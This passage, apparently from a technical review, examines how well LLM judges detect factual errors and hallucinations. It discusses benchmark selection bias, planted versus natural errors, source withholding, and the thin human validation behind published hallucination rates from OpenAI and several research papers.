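The second column of figures is essentially the Rogan-Gladen correction, which made results worse overall on three of the four tasks. It did worst when the calibration data came from GPT-3.5, the model with the fewest errors overall. With that data, the average distance on the CNN/DM summaries rose from 4.5 to 65.6 points because so few errors were available for measuring sensitivity. Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the best system, but a developer whose only system has a 2% error rate has no worse system to use.

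Setting the judge's threshold so that missed errors and false alarms cancel out improved the estimates on every task. But they were still off by 2 to 6 points, which is about as large as the good models' error rates, or larger. Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy, the score the leaderboard uses, made the estimates worse on all four tasks.

### Ranking systems

A judge with a consistent bias could still rank systems correctly. To test this, Godbole and Jia compared every pair of systems in the eight datasets that had at least six. They counted a judge as wrong on a pair if it found a significant difference where the human labels showed none, or missed one that the labels showed. On average, GPT-4-turbo was wrong on 26% of pairs and Bespoke-7B on 20%.

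This is less serious than it sounds because these two judges never found a significant difference in the wrong direction, though MiniCheck-RoBERTa did for one pair. The results also depend on how much the systems' error rates differ. In LFQA, error rates run from 7% to 79%, and Bespoke-7B got all 15 pairs right. In TofuEval-MediaSum, all six systems have error rates between 18% and 21%, and GPT-4-turbo found five differences that the human labels do not support. Two versions of a current model are more likely to have similar error rates, as in TofuEval-MediaSum.

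Godbole and Jia acknowledge that six systems are few for this kind of test. Comparable studies of machine translation use 10 to 16, and many of the pairs here have too few labelled claims to show a real difference. The analysis also assumes that the human labels are accurate and mostly unambiguous. That assumption is weakest for AggreFact-CNN. Seo and colleagues rechecked a sample of it and overturned or removed many of the "unsupported" labels, so some of the errors that GPT-4-turbo was counted as missing there were probably not errors.

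### Errors in the source's own words

Godbole and Jia also looked at which errors the judges missed. They sorted claims into five bands by the share of each claim's two-word sequences that also appear in the source. In summaries and long answers, the judges caught only about half of the errors in the band with the most overlap. They were also more likely to flag correct claims as errors when the claims shared few words with the source. A judge like this partly measures copying, so it would penalise a model for paraphrasing well and pass one that copies a sentence but changes one number.

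High overlap makes the Moon-landing errors at the start subtle, and current models given a source probably make proportionally more errors of this kind. A short program can check a validation set for the problem by computing the overlap, without any labelling. Godbole and Jia recommend drawing claims for human validation from every overlap band.

Long sources cause a separate problem for judges that read only a few hundred words at a time. The program running them cuts the source into pieces and accepts a claim if any single piece supports it. When Godbole and Jia limited Bespoke-7B to 500-word pieces, its specificity on the longer WiCE sources fell from 84% to 63%, because it could no longer confirm correct claims that combine facts from distant parts of a document.

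### FaithBench: only the disputed cases

Bao and colleagues built FaithBench to cover newer models and harder errors. They used summaries that the company Vectara had collected for its hallucination leaderboard, and chose ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. All ten had summarised the same passages. Vectara included some of these passages specifically to trick models, for instance by mixing facts about two people in the same profession.

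Bao and colleagues then used five automatic detectors to choose which passages people would label. They called a summary challenging if the detectors disagreed about it, and kept the 115 passages with at least seven challenging summaries out of ten. Removing passages that were garbled or full of sports jargon left 66. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the errors, with two or three per summary.

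The detectors did little better than guessing. Bao and colleagues counted a summary as wrong if it had an unwanted or questionable error, and about two-thirds did. Against those labels, GPT-4-turbo had the highest balanced accuracy, 57.7%, and GPT-3.5-turbo the lowest, 44.9%. On LLM-AggreFact, the same two models score in the seventies.

The selection accounts for much of this. If five detectors split three to two over a summary, either three or two of them are right, so their average accuracy on it is 60% or 40%, however good they are overall. If two judges are equally accurate, keeping only the cases where they disagree lowers both to exactly 50%, whether their accuracy was 80% or 99% before.

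The mechanical effect is weaker for detectors that took no part in the selection. Three versions of MiniCheck, for example, scored between 50.5% and 55.0%. Their poor results suggest that the cases really are hard or that the labels are debatable. The labels may be debatable because even specialists agreed poorly about borderline errors.

FaithBench scores cannot be reweighted to estimate ordinary performance, because a summary on which all five detectors agreed was included only if at least seven other summaries of the same passage were disputed. Bao and colleagues say that their rankings of models and detectors hold only for challenging samples. The benchmark is still useful for deciding whether to add a new judge to a panel, since a judge that does well on it can settle cases on which older judges disagree.

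The models in FaithBench are also old now. Hobbs and Hinson cite Vectara's leaderboard for October 2026, where the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. All of these are higher than the 5.6% of GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Either newer models summarise less faithfully, or Vectara's detector is less accurate on their style of writing. The detector Vectara had at the time of FaithBench scored 55.7% on the benchmark, so the second explanation is hard to dismiss.

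### Running out of natural errors

Updating a benchmark means finding new errors, and this gets harder as models improve. Bae, Na and colleagues (2026), in *ReFEree*, ran into the problem with code summaries, which explain in plain language what a piece of a program does. They had three models describe 100 functions each, and three annotators marked the mistakes:

| Type of error | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | CodeLlama 7B | GPT-4o-mini | Total |
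|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 14 | 23 | 15 | 52 |
| Wrong data type | 24 | 24 | 10 | 58 |
| Wrong account of what the code does | 51 | 55 | 28 | 134 |
| Irrelevant or unverifiable content | 39 | 52 | 36 | 127 |
| Other | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |

Bae and colleagues decided that natural summaries had too few errors, spread too unevenly across error types, to test a judge properly, so for their benchmark they told ChatGPT to put at least one false sentence into each of 2,055 summaries. Only 65 of the finished summaries were fully consistent with the code according to human-checked labels, so the benchmark has very few clean summaries on which to measure false alarms.

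The natural set was closer to adequate than the paper suggests. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 points takes about 62 errors, and the two rarer error types had 52 and 58. Another 60 summaries would probably have been enough. But two of the three models were small and error-prone. Collecting 62 data-type errors from GPT-4o-mini alone would take about 620 summaries, and more with a better model.

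RAGTruth's best case would require much more labelling. GPT-4 got 0.6% of claims wrong when answering from web passages, so by the same calculation, finding 62 of its errors would take over 10,000 labelled claims. As models improve, people must label more claims to find each error. This is why benchmark builders tend to use weak models, trick passages, disputed cases or planted errors, each of which changes what the judge has to detect.

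### Borrowing a sensitivity from a benchmark

Developers with few errors in their own output may take a judge's sensitivity from a public benchmark and measure only its specificity themselves, but the corrected error rate then depends heavily on which part of the benchmark they use. If the judge from the earlier example flags 6.5% of claims and has a specificity of 95%, the corrected error rate is 6.3% using GPT-4-turbo's lowest sensitivity on LLM-AggreFact (29%) and 1.9% using its highest (86%). Picking the part most like the product narrows the range, but sensitivity can still differ a lot between tasks that look alike, as it does between the two TofuEval sets.

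Benchmarks of real model errors are better for rejecting judges than for approving them. A judge that misses half the errors GPT-3.5 made in interview summaries is unlikely to do better on a newer model's errors, which are fewer and probably subtler. But a judge that catches 91% of the errors in RAGTruth, as GauntletScore does, may still miss most of a current model's errors.

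## Controlled experiments: planted errors and withheld sources

At a 2% error rate, people have to label about 3,000 claims to find 60 natural errors. Planting 60 errors takes only 60 edits, and, as *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) points out, the tester knows exactly which words are wrong. The tester can also choose how subtle each error is and plant plenty of the rare types.

Planting errors also gives each faulty text a correct version to compare it with, which exposes judges that flag many texts whether or not they contain errors. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers planted eight kinds of errors in verified runs of AI agents working with patient records, then compared each of the 416 faulty runs with its correct counterpart. Six open-weight judges that saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs. Some of the planted errors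 left the final answer unchanged, so these judges read the same text in both versions. A judge that flags 56% of correct answers will therefore appear to catch 56% of those errors, although it can't detect them.

### How to plant an error

Most testers follow roughly the same four steps:

1. Start from a correct text. Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, had people verify a small set of summaries first. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, started from human reviews of scientific papers and kept those that a model found consistent with the final assessment of the paper.
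2. Choose a type of error that fits. A wrong dose only works in an answer that mentions a drug. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), two models list the types that suit each medical answer, and only types that both choose go forward.
3. Have a person or a model make one change and leave the rest alone.
4. Check that the change really created an error.

The last step, checking that the edit introduced an error, is the hardest to get right. Lin and colleagues ask a model whether the edited sentence still means the same as the original, and discard the edit if it does. But an edit can change a sentence's meaning and leave it true. If a reviewer praised a paper's experiments on text and the edit changes "text" to "images", the paper may well contain experiments on both.

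Laban and colleagues have people label each edited summary. Comparing an edit with a verified original is easy, so annotator agreement reached about 0.9, and each example cost a twentieth as much as in earlier benchmarks. Human checks introduce their own bias, because reviewers throw out real errors that are too subtle for them to notice.

### From one word to a whole paragraph

Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, tested how the size of a planted error affects a judge. Their benchmark, KUDGE, draws mainly on questions about Korean culture. An annotator put false information into 88 answers that people had rated highly, changing a word, a sentence or a paragraph. Three reviewers then checked the edits, and the researchers dropped 34 in which the reviewers could not identify an error. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the remaining 54 answers, and the researchers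 read their comments to see whether they had noticed the error:

| Size of the change | Answers | Noticed by GPT-4o | Noticed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| Sentence | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Paragraph | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| All | 54 | 9 | 9 |

The overall sensitivity of 17% depends on how many edits of each size the annotator made. With equal numbers of each size, the same detection rates would give 30% for GPT-4o and 36% for Claude.

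Both models did better when they saw the false answer next to the original. GPT-4o named the right error in 26 cases and Claude in 32, but GPT-4o also invented a difference in 13 cases and Claude in 16. A judge in everyday use has no correct version to compare with. Both models are long out of date, so these figures are mostly of historical interest.

### Answers that get steadily worse

In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) planted errors in stages. They took 100 questions from Google searches, with long reference answers mostly from Wikipedia. Their program paraphrases each answer, finds the phrases that carry facts, drops any that share a word with the question, and has a model rank the rest by importance. It splits about the top 80% of these phrases into four groups, and a model replaces one group at a time with plausible falsehoods.

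This produces five answers per question, A0 to A4. A0 is correct, and each later answer keeps the errors of the one before it. For a question about US Independence Day, A1 moves the Declaration of Independence from July 4, 1776 to August 5. A2 changes the year to 1781, and by A4 the text has the colonies escaping Spanish rule.

Two evaluators compared 80 edited answers with a human expert's versions, without knowing which was which, and 82.5% of the comparisons ended in a tie. The evaluators' choices agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.11.

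Gharsallah and colleagues then tested whether scores fell as errors accumulated. Six open models served as ordinary judges, comparing each answer with the reference answer and giving it a whole-number score from 1 to 5. The widely used program RAGAS instead splits both answers into claims and calculates F1 from the matches. In a cheaper variant, an open model splits the text and a small classifier compares the claims. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, while Kendall's tau considers only their order. A perfect result on either measure is −1.

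| Method | Pearson (95% interval) | Kendall's tau (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 (−0.90 to −0.85) | −0.95 (−0.97 to −0.93) |
| Llama 3.3 70B with a classifier | −0.83 (−0.86 to −0.80) | −0.94 (−0.96 to −0.92) |
| Gemma 3 12B with a classifier | −0.82 (−0.85 to −0.79) | −0.96 (−0.98 to −0.94) |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | −0.74 (−0.78 to −0.70) | −0.86 (−0.88 to −0.84) |
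| Phi-4 14B as judge | −0.74 (−0.78 to −0.70) | −0.81 (−0.83 to −0.78) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B as judge | −0.71 (−0.75 to −0.66) | −0.76 (−0.79 to −0.72) |
| Gemma 3 4B as judge | −0.63 (−0.69 to −0.58) | −0.79 (−0.82 to −0.77) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B as judge | −0.63 (−0.68 to −0.57) | −0.72 (−0.76 to −0.67) |
| Prometheus 2 7B as judge | −0.62 (−0.67 to −0.56) | −0.70 (−0.75 to −0.66) |

Prometheus 2 did worst, despite being trained specifically for grading. Its average scores changed much less from A0 to A4 because it often marked down correct answers and missed errors.

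The design favours RAGAS, which roughly calculates the share of facts that match the reference. Each level falsifies about another fifth of the facts, so the average RAGAS score falls from 1 to about 0.2, in line with the share of facts left unaltered. A judge limited to five whole-number scores can't track that share as closely.

The correlations also depend very little on whether a method separates A0 from A1, the distinction that matters most when errors are rare. A method that gave A0 and A1 the same score on every question but ranked the other levels perfectly would have a tau of −0.95, the same as RAGAS's, if tau were calculated question by question with the usual adjustment for ties. Developers of judges should ask for the A0 and A1 scores separately. The models are also old, since the experiments date from a 2025 workshop paper.

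### SummEdits and HaluEval

The way testers create errors can change which judge looks best. In FactCC, an older benchmark, a program inserted errors using rules such as swapping a number or a pronoun. Laban and colleagues tested judges on 150 FactCC examples. Two small specialised checkers, SummaC and QAFactEval, reached balanced accuracies of 97% and 94%, while GPT-4 reached at most 91%. They suspected that the specialised checkers had become tuned to the quirks of such simple errors.

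The SummEdits benchmark contains edited summaries from ten fields, including law and sales. On this benchmark, GPT-4 beat QAFactEval but scored 8% below people, and most other language models performed close to chance. *SummExecEdit* (2024), a later benchmark of edited summaries, was also hard for newer models. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 73% accurate.

For HaluEval, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write false answers in two ways and then pick the more plausible one. They made 30,000 examples this way, 10,000 each for questions, dialogues and summaries. ChatGPT's accuracy at recognising these false answers was 63% on questions and 59% on summaries, where guessing gives 50%. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports that a newer judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 85% on the questions but only 64% on the dialogues when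 given the supporting text.

HaluEval also includes 5,000 natural ChatGPT replies, and people found hallucinations in 977 of them. A judge that never flagged anything would score 80.5% on these replies, and none of the 11 models that Li and colleagues tested did better. ChatGPT's accuracy of 79% therefore doesn't show that natural errors are easier to detect than planted ones.

### Whether the results carry over

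Planted errors cause spectrum bias if they are easier to detect than natural errors or different in kind. The term comes from medicine, where a test may look excellent when researchers try it on very ill patients and healthy volunteers, then do much worse in a clinic full of early and doubtful cases.

In machine translation, planted errors are well known to differ in kind from natural ones. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) cites Guerreiro and colleagues, who argue that synthetic errors differ fundamentally from real ones, in which a translation may lose all connection with the original sentence. *OptArgus* (2026), which tests detectors on optimisation models written by AI, notes that a natural output can contain several interacting errors, while planting usually introduces a single isolated error.

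Editing can also leave traces, which Belikova and Rykov call construction artifacts. In the Independence Day example, A1 moves the Declaration to August 5 but still says that Congress had voted for independence "two days earlier, on July 2", so a judge could catch the error from the inconsistent dates without knowing any history.

HalluPeer offers the most direct comparison. Two experts checked 1,161 genuine reviews from NeurIPS 2024 against the papers and found 20 with errors (1.7%). Lin and colleagues ran several judges on these reviews and on reviews with planted errors. They had trained two of the judges on planted errors from a different conference.

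| Judge | Planted errors caught | False alarms, planted set | Natural errors caught | False alarms, natural set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | about 80% | 20 of 20 | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61% | about 35% | 19 of 20 | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 85% | about 13% | 20 of 20 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 87% | about 11% | 16 of 20 | 23% |

(The false-alarm rates for the planted set follow from the published accuracy and sensitivity if half the reviews contain an error, which fits the published precision.)

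The planted errors were not generally easier to catch than the natural ones. Untrained Qwen3-32B missed 39% of the planted errors but only one of the 20 natural errors, a gap too large to be chance even with so few natural errors. However, the experts may have noticed mainly the obvious natural errors, and these were made by human reviewers, not models.

Training on planted errors helped judges much less on natural errors than on planted ones. It raised Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy from 63% to 86% on the planted set, but only from 83% to 89% on the natural set, where there was less room to improve. The trained judges also raised about twice as many false alarms on genuine reviews as on the planted set. Trained Qwen3-32B flagged 272 genuine reviews, including all 20 with errors, so only 7% of its flags were correct. Claude Opus 4.7, with no special training, caught 17 of the 20 and raised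 three false alarms.

Other comparisons had the opposite result. In Iwamoto and colleagues' newspaper study, GPT-5.4 did three times as well on planted errors as on real corrections. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) tested the small checker MiniCheck on the beginnings of sentences. MiniCheck's F1 was 0.73 on text from SummEdits but 0.33 on text from RAGTruth, whose errors are natural rather than planted.

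That second gap may come entirely from the difference in error rates. Harary and colleagues balanced the SummEdits examples but do not describe doing so for RAGTruth. A judge with 70% sensitivity and 78% specificity on both would have an F1 of 0.73 if half the examples were wrong and 0.33 if 8% were. In LLM-AggreFact's version of RAGTruth, 8% of claims are wrong.

No fixed discount converts a judge's score on planted errors into its score on natural ones. The usual reply is that planted errors can still show that a judge is inadequate, even if they can't show that it is adequate. In the clinical study, for example, the researchers made the agent skip a required laboratory check in 38 runs, and the benchmark's original grader accepted all 38. A grader like that will miss the same omission in real use, however rare it is.

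A missed planted error is weaker evidence against a judge when testers have made the errors unusually hard to detect. HaluEval, for example, deliberately keeps the most plausible falsehood. Qwen3-32B missed 39% of the planted errors in HalluPeer but caught nearly all the natural errors that experts had found, so a developer who relied on the planted errors alone might have wrongly rejected it. A miss is strong evidence against a judge if the model being checked could plausibly make the same mistake.

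### Withholding the source

Kumar and colleagues gave the same judge the same outputs and instructions, once with the source and once without.

In one RAGTruth example, a user asks how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replies that the passages it retrieved don't include the cost. The judge found nothing wrong in three attempts without the passages, but flagged the answer at once when given them, because one passage lists a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

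Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each judged 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact with and without the source. The sample had 100 claims from each part of the dataset, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. False alarms on supported claims fell from 43% to 15% when the source was included. Some of the human labels are doubtful, but this can't easily explain the gain, because each judge was scored against the same labels both times.

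Choosing a better judge made little difference by comparison. Without the source, the three judges were within about two points of each other, even though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini.

More evidence is not always better. On 632 sentences from FRANK's news summaries, Kumar and colleagues also gave Gemini a reference summary, a correct summary of the same article by a person:

| Evidence shown to the judge | Errors flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
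|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The judge apparently treated anything missing from the reference summary as unsupported, even when it also had the article. On HaluEval's questions, which have one correct answer each, giving the judge a reference answer worked better than giving it the supporting text (0.919 against 0.852).

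Annotators and the judge must see the same evidence, or the validation will measure the difference in evidence. If annotators read the whole article and the judge gets only the summary, most of their disagreements won't reflect how well the judge reasons, and switching to a more expensive model would help very little. The same problem arises when the judge reads search snippets while annotators open the full papers, or when annotators miss a web page that the judge found.

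A judge that searches for its own evidence needs two tests. One gives it the annotators' evidence and measures its reasoning. The other lets it search and measures the system users will depend on.

Annotators may not need to save everything they read. In RAGTruth, the judge found 91% of the errors when given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source text, and 93% when given the whole source. With the shorter text, false alarms rose by about a tenth. But the saved text has to come from the right document. When Kumar and colleagues substituted a source from another question, the judge raised 20.9 false alarms per correct answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no source.

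## Validation reports from developers and users of judges

Companies that publish hallucination rates give much less detail about the judge than about the models it checks. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 has one sentence on how the company validated its judge. The company wrote even less about the judge in its cards for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

### How OpenAI checked its GPT-5 judge

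OpenAI used a language model with web access to check responses for major and minor factual errors. The prompts resembled real ChatGPT conversations. People independently assessed the claims the judge extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand, found that the judge tended to identify more real errors than the people did, and treated this as a reason to trust the judge.

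OpenAI published these rates from the judge's verdicts:

| Model | Claims wrong | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 Main, the faster model | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-5 Thinking made about one error for every three responses, but only one response in 21 had a major error, so most of its errors must have been minor unless they were heavily concentrated in a few responses. The 75% figure covers only whether a claim is factual. OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 Thinking had 78% fewer responses with a major error than o3 also depends on the judge separating major errors from minor ones, but OpenAI reports no check of how well it does this.

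### What the missing numbers would change

OpenAI doesn't say how many claims people assessed. If it was 100, the 95% interval for agreement runs from 66% to 82%, and if it was 1,000, from 72% to 78%. A larger sample makes the agreement figure more precise, but a reader would still need to know how many claims each side marked as wrong. All three of these sets of 1,000 claims give 75% agreement:

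| | Marked wrong by people | Flagged by the judge | Marked by both | Sensitivity against the human labels | Specificity against the human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are common | 500 | 500 | 375 | 75% | 75% |
| The judge flags few claims | 295 | 45 | 45 | 15% | 100% |
| People mark few claims | 45 | 295 | 45 | 100% | 74% |

In the second row, the judge flags 4.5% of claims, its rate for GPT-5 Thinking. At that rate, the judge and the people could agree on 75% of claims only if the people marked as errors at least 205 claims that the judge had passed. For the judge to have found more real errors than the people did, most of those marks would have to be mistakes.

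OpenAI more likely validated the judge on claims with many more errors than GPT-5 Thinking normally makes. Or the verdicts may have included a third option such as "unsure", which leaves more room for disagreement. If the claims were unusually difficult, agreement on everyday output would be higher than 75%, but OpenAI didn't publish enough to work out how much higher.

### What the inspection supports

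The inspection is reasonable evidence that the human labelers missed errors. Re-annotation studies also found missed errors in several benchmarks, so a judge that agrees with human labels 75% of the time may be right more often than that. Having people label the claims independently was also good practice.

This is weaker evidence that the judge is accurate enough for the rates OpenAI published. If the judge was right in four out of five disagreements, it would still be wrong on 5% of the validation claims, more than the 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims that it flagged. Any errors that both the judge and the people missed would add to that 5%. OpenAI also doesn't say how often the inspectors sided with the judge, or whether they knew which verdict was the judge's.

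The comparison between models is more reliable than the individual error rates, at least for telling which model is better. If the judge has 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity on both models, the true error rates are 1.9% for GPT-5 Thinking and 12.6% for o3, an improvement of 85% instead of the 65% OpenAI reports. But the newer model's errors may be harder to detect. If the judge has no false positives but detects only 40% of GPT-5 Thinking's errors and 80% of o3's, the true rates are 11.3% and 15.9%, an improvement of 29%.

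OpenAI used o3 to judge answers on LongFact and FActScore, including o3's own, and describes no human check of its judgments. If o3 accepted its own mistakes, its measured error rate would be too low. This bias would lead OpenAI to understate GPT-5 Thinking's advantage over o3, which it reports as more than fivefold.

### Reports on later models

By December 2025 the published rates were much lower. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking, with browsing, had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas, such as law and current news. A judge with web access again checked responses to ChatGPT-like prompts. The section on hallucinations describes no human check of the judge and gives neither its sensitivity nor its specificity. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, does caution that the models that detected the errors "may make errors themselves".

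If a judge flags fewer than 1% of claims, false alarms can't exceed 1% of claims, but the low rate doesn't limit how many errors the judge misses.

OpenAI did look into the judges for two other tests in the same card. In a test with images related to self-harm, it examined responses that the judge had marked as failures and found false alarms. It also traced part of a drop in resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) to problems with the judge. Examining only the failures, like labelling only flagged claims, can't reveal errors that the judge passed.

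The two cards' results for GPT-5 Thinking are also hard to reconcile. In August, OpenAI reported that 4.5% of the model's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its responses had a major error. According to Aigazine, the December figures for the same model were 1.1% and 7.3%. So the share of wrong claims fell by three quarters, while the share of responses with a major error rose by half. OpenAI notes that it runs comparisons on the latest version of each older model, and a version that wrote much longer responses could produce this pattern. New prompts or a changed judge could also produce it. Human labels for each test would help show what caused it.

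Later reports concentrate on conversations in which users had flagged an error. For GPT-5.4, Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* quotes OpenAI as saying that claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and responses 18% less likely to contain an error. Both figures are relative, and they have at least two possible explanations. One is that GPT-5.4's responses contain about 22% more claims. Another is that, if lengths are equal and errors independent, GPT-5.2 made errors in about four out of five of these responses. The OpenAI card for GPT-5.5 lists only one hallucination test, which also uses flagged conversations.

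In its test of GPT-6 Astra on such conversations, OpenAI also counted the responses that repeat the error the user had flagged. A repeated error is much easier to judge because the user has already pointed it out. But the user's flag is itself a human label that may be wrong, and this measure ignores new errors. The section's text doesn't state the number of conversations or report any human check of the judge. The jailbreak table elsewhere in the same card has 95% intervals.

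Using flagged conversations would reduce the number of responses people have to read in a human check. At the 12.2% that OpenAI first published for GPT-5.6 Sol, they would need to read about 490 responses to find 60 faulty ones, and at Astra's 4.2%, about 1,430. However, the results don't convert into an error rate for ordinary traffic. OpenAI made such a conversion for a bias test in the GPT-5.2 card by choosing prompts about ten times harder than ordinary traffic and dividing the measured rate by ten. A fixed divisor can't replace known sampling probabilities, because the ratio between the measured and ordinary rates may differ from one model to the next.

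Anthropic's tests for Claude Mythos Preview rely more on short-answer questions, going by *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the company's system card. The model got 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified right. On ECLeKTic, a set of questions in 12 languages drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, it answered 12.1% of the questions incorrectly and said "unsure" to 55.2%, so about 27% of the answers it attempted were wrong. Comparing a short answer with a reference answer is simpler than checking open-ended claims on the web, so a judge needs less validation for it. The results are also weaker evidence about long responses.

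### A check on 100 responses

Researchers who use a judge in a paper often validate it on about 100 items. In *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied questions with false premises, such as why David Trimble won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1999 (he won it in 1998). OpenAI's o3-mini judged whether each response was correct by comparing it with a reference answer. Two computer science students independently labelled 100 random responses, and the kappa between them was 0.877. Wang and colleagues then dropped the responses the students disagreed on and calculated a kappa of 0.936 between the judge and the students.

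Wang and colleagues mention only in the appendix that they dropped the responses on which the students disagreed. The main text presents the kappa of 0.936 as near-perfect agreement with human judgments. The paper doesn't report how many responses were dropped or how many were correct. If about half of the 100 responses were correct, the two kappas imply that the students disagreed on six and the judge was wrong on three of the other 94.

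Including the six disputed responses removes the judge's apparent lead over the students. The students gave opposite answers on each of these, so the judge must disagree with one of them every time, which adds an average of three disagreements with each student. The judge then disagrees with each student on an average of six responses out of 100, for a kappa of about 0.88, the same as between the students. If a third person had settled the six cases, the judge's kappa could have been from 0.82 to 0.94.

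The exclusion probably matters little for the paper's conclusions, because Wang and colleagues report differences of 10 or 20 points or more between methods, and errors in their data are common. The same procedure would distort the results far more where errors are rare, since people tend to disagree about subtle errors. Suppose two annotators disagree on 8 of the 20 errors in the 1,000-claim example. If the judge catches all 12 undisputed errors and 4 of the disputed ones, its sensitivity is 80%, but dropping the disputed claims raises it to 100%.

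A random sample of 100 would be too small, because 13% of such samples contain no errors when the error rate is 2%.

### Claims about customer calls

Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) also removed disputed items in *FECT*, but they reported how many and why. They work at Cresta, whose software answers questions about conversations between customers and call-centre staff. A typical claim is that the customer chose a plan because it covers a specific dentist. The conversation may never state this outright, so checking the claim takes interpretation.

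Two annotators first labelled claims without guidance, and their kappa was only 0.28. Shin and colleagues then wrote a procedure for checking each claim in parts. Annotators first look for explicit mentions of concrete things, such as the plan and the dentist. They then look for evidence, which may be implicit, for descriptive words such as "specific" and interpretive words such as "chose" or "frustrated". Last, they check the relation between the parts, such as whether the dentist was really the reason for the choice. With this procedure, kappa rose to 0.58.

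Discussion showed that some of the remaining disagreements had no right answer. For example, one claim called a customer frustrated when the customer was "concerned" about a card that hadn't arrived. Shin and colleagues set aside 84 such claims, 31 about feelings and 53 about relations such as cause and effect. Kappa on the rest was 0.82, partly because they had excluded the hardest cases.

The finished benchmark has 410 claims about invented conversations modelled on real ones, and 65 of the claims (16%) are wrong. Shin and colleagues tested 17 models, most of them with four prompts, and ran each combination ten times. These results show how differently the judges behaved:

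| Judge and prompt | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, annotators' procedure with written reasoning | 83% | 88% | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, short prompt with written reasoning | 92% | 76% | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, short prompt with written reasoning | 41% | 96% | 0.58 |

The procedure helped o1 and GPT-4o but lowered the scores of the newer Claude models. Shin and colleagues had adjusted the procedure's format using only o1, which may partly explain why o1 ranked first.

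The paper's confidence intervals, about 2 points either way for o1's sensitivity, cover only the variation between the ten runs. The uncertainty from having just 65 errors is much larger, with an interval from 72% to 90%, and rerunning the judge on the same claims can't reduce it. The small gaps between the leading judges are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

Shin and colleagues give the class sizes, so a developer can work out o1's precision on data with a different share of incorrect claims. The model wrongly flagged roughly 7 of 345 correct claims, a specificity of about 98%. If only 2% of claims were incorrect, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, its precision would fall from 88% to about 44%.

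The 84 ambiguous claims outnumber the errors, and it is also unknown how many of them o1 flagged. If it flagged half, those would make up about 40% of its flags.

### Labels from physicians

In medicine, the harm an error could do matters as much as whether the error is present. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) had physicians label model responses about case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The study measures the models without using a judge, but validating a medical judge would require labels of this kind.

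The models had to put a patient's history in order, interpret laboratory results and predict the diagnosis. Physicians highlighted each hallucinated passage, chose its type from a menu and rated its risk from 0 (none) to 5 (catastrophic). One response wrongly listed an irregular pulse among the findings in the emergency department.

The labelling tool stores each physician's marks separately, along with the task and the model. A developer could therefore compare a judge with each physician, including on disputed cases, and calculate its sensitivity to high-risk errors alone. However, physicians select the model before labelling its response, so their opinion of that model could influence their marks. Six levels of risk are also too many for a small validation set, so a developer would probably have to merge them into two.

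### The validation reports compared

The next table covers the reports that describe a judge's verdicts on factual errors in open-ended output:

| Report | What people checked | Errors in the set | Who labelled | Reported about the judge | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Claims, number not given | Not given | People, not described further | 75% agreement, inspection of disagreements | Sample size, sensitivity, specificity, interval |
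| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | No check described | Not given | Nobody mentioned | A caution that judges make errors | Any comparison with human labels |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | No check described | Not given | Users, who flagged the original errors | Nothing on accuracy | Any comparison with human labels |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 responses, less the disputed ones | Not given | Two computer science students | Kappa of 0.936 | Number dropped, sensitivity, specificity, interval |
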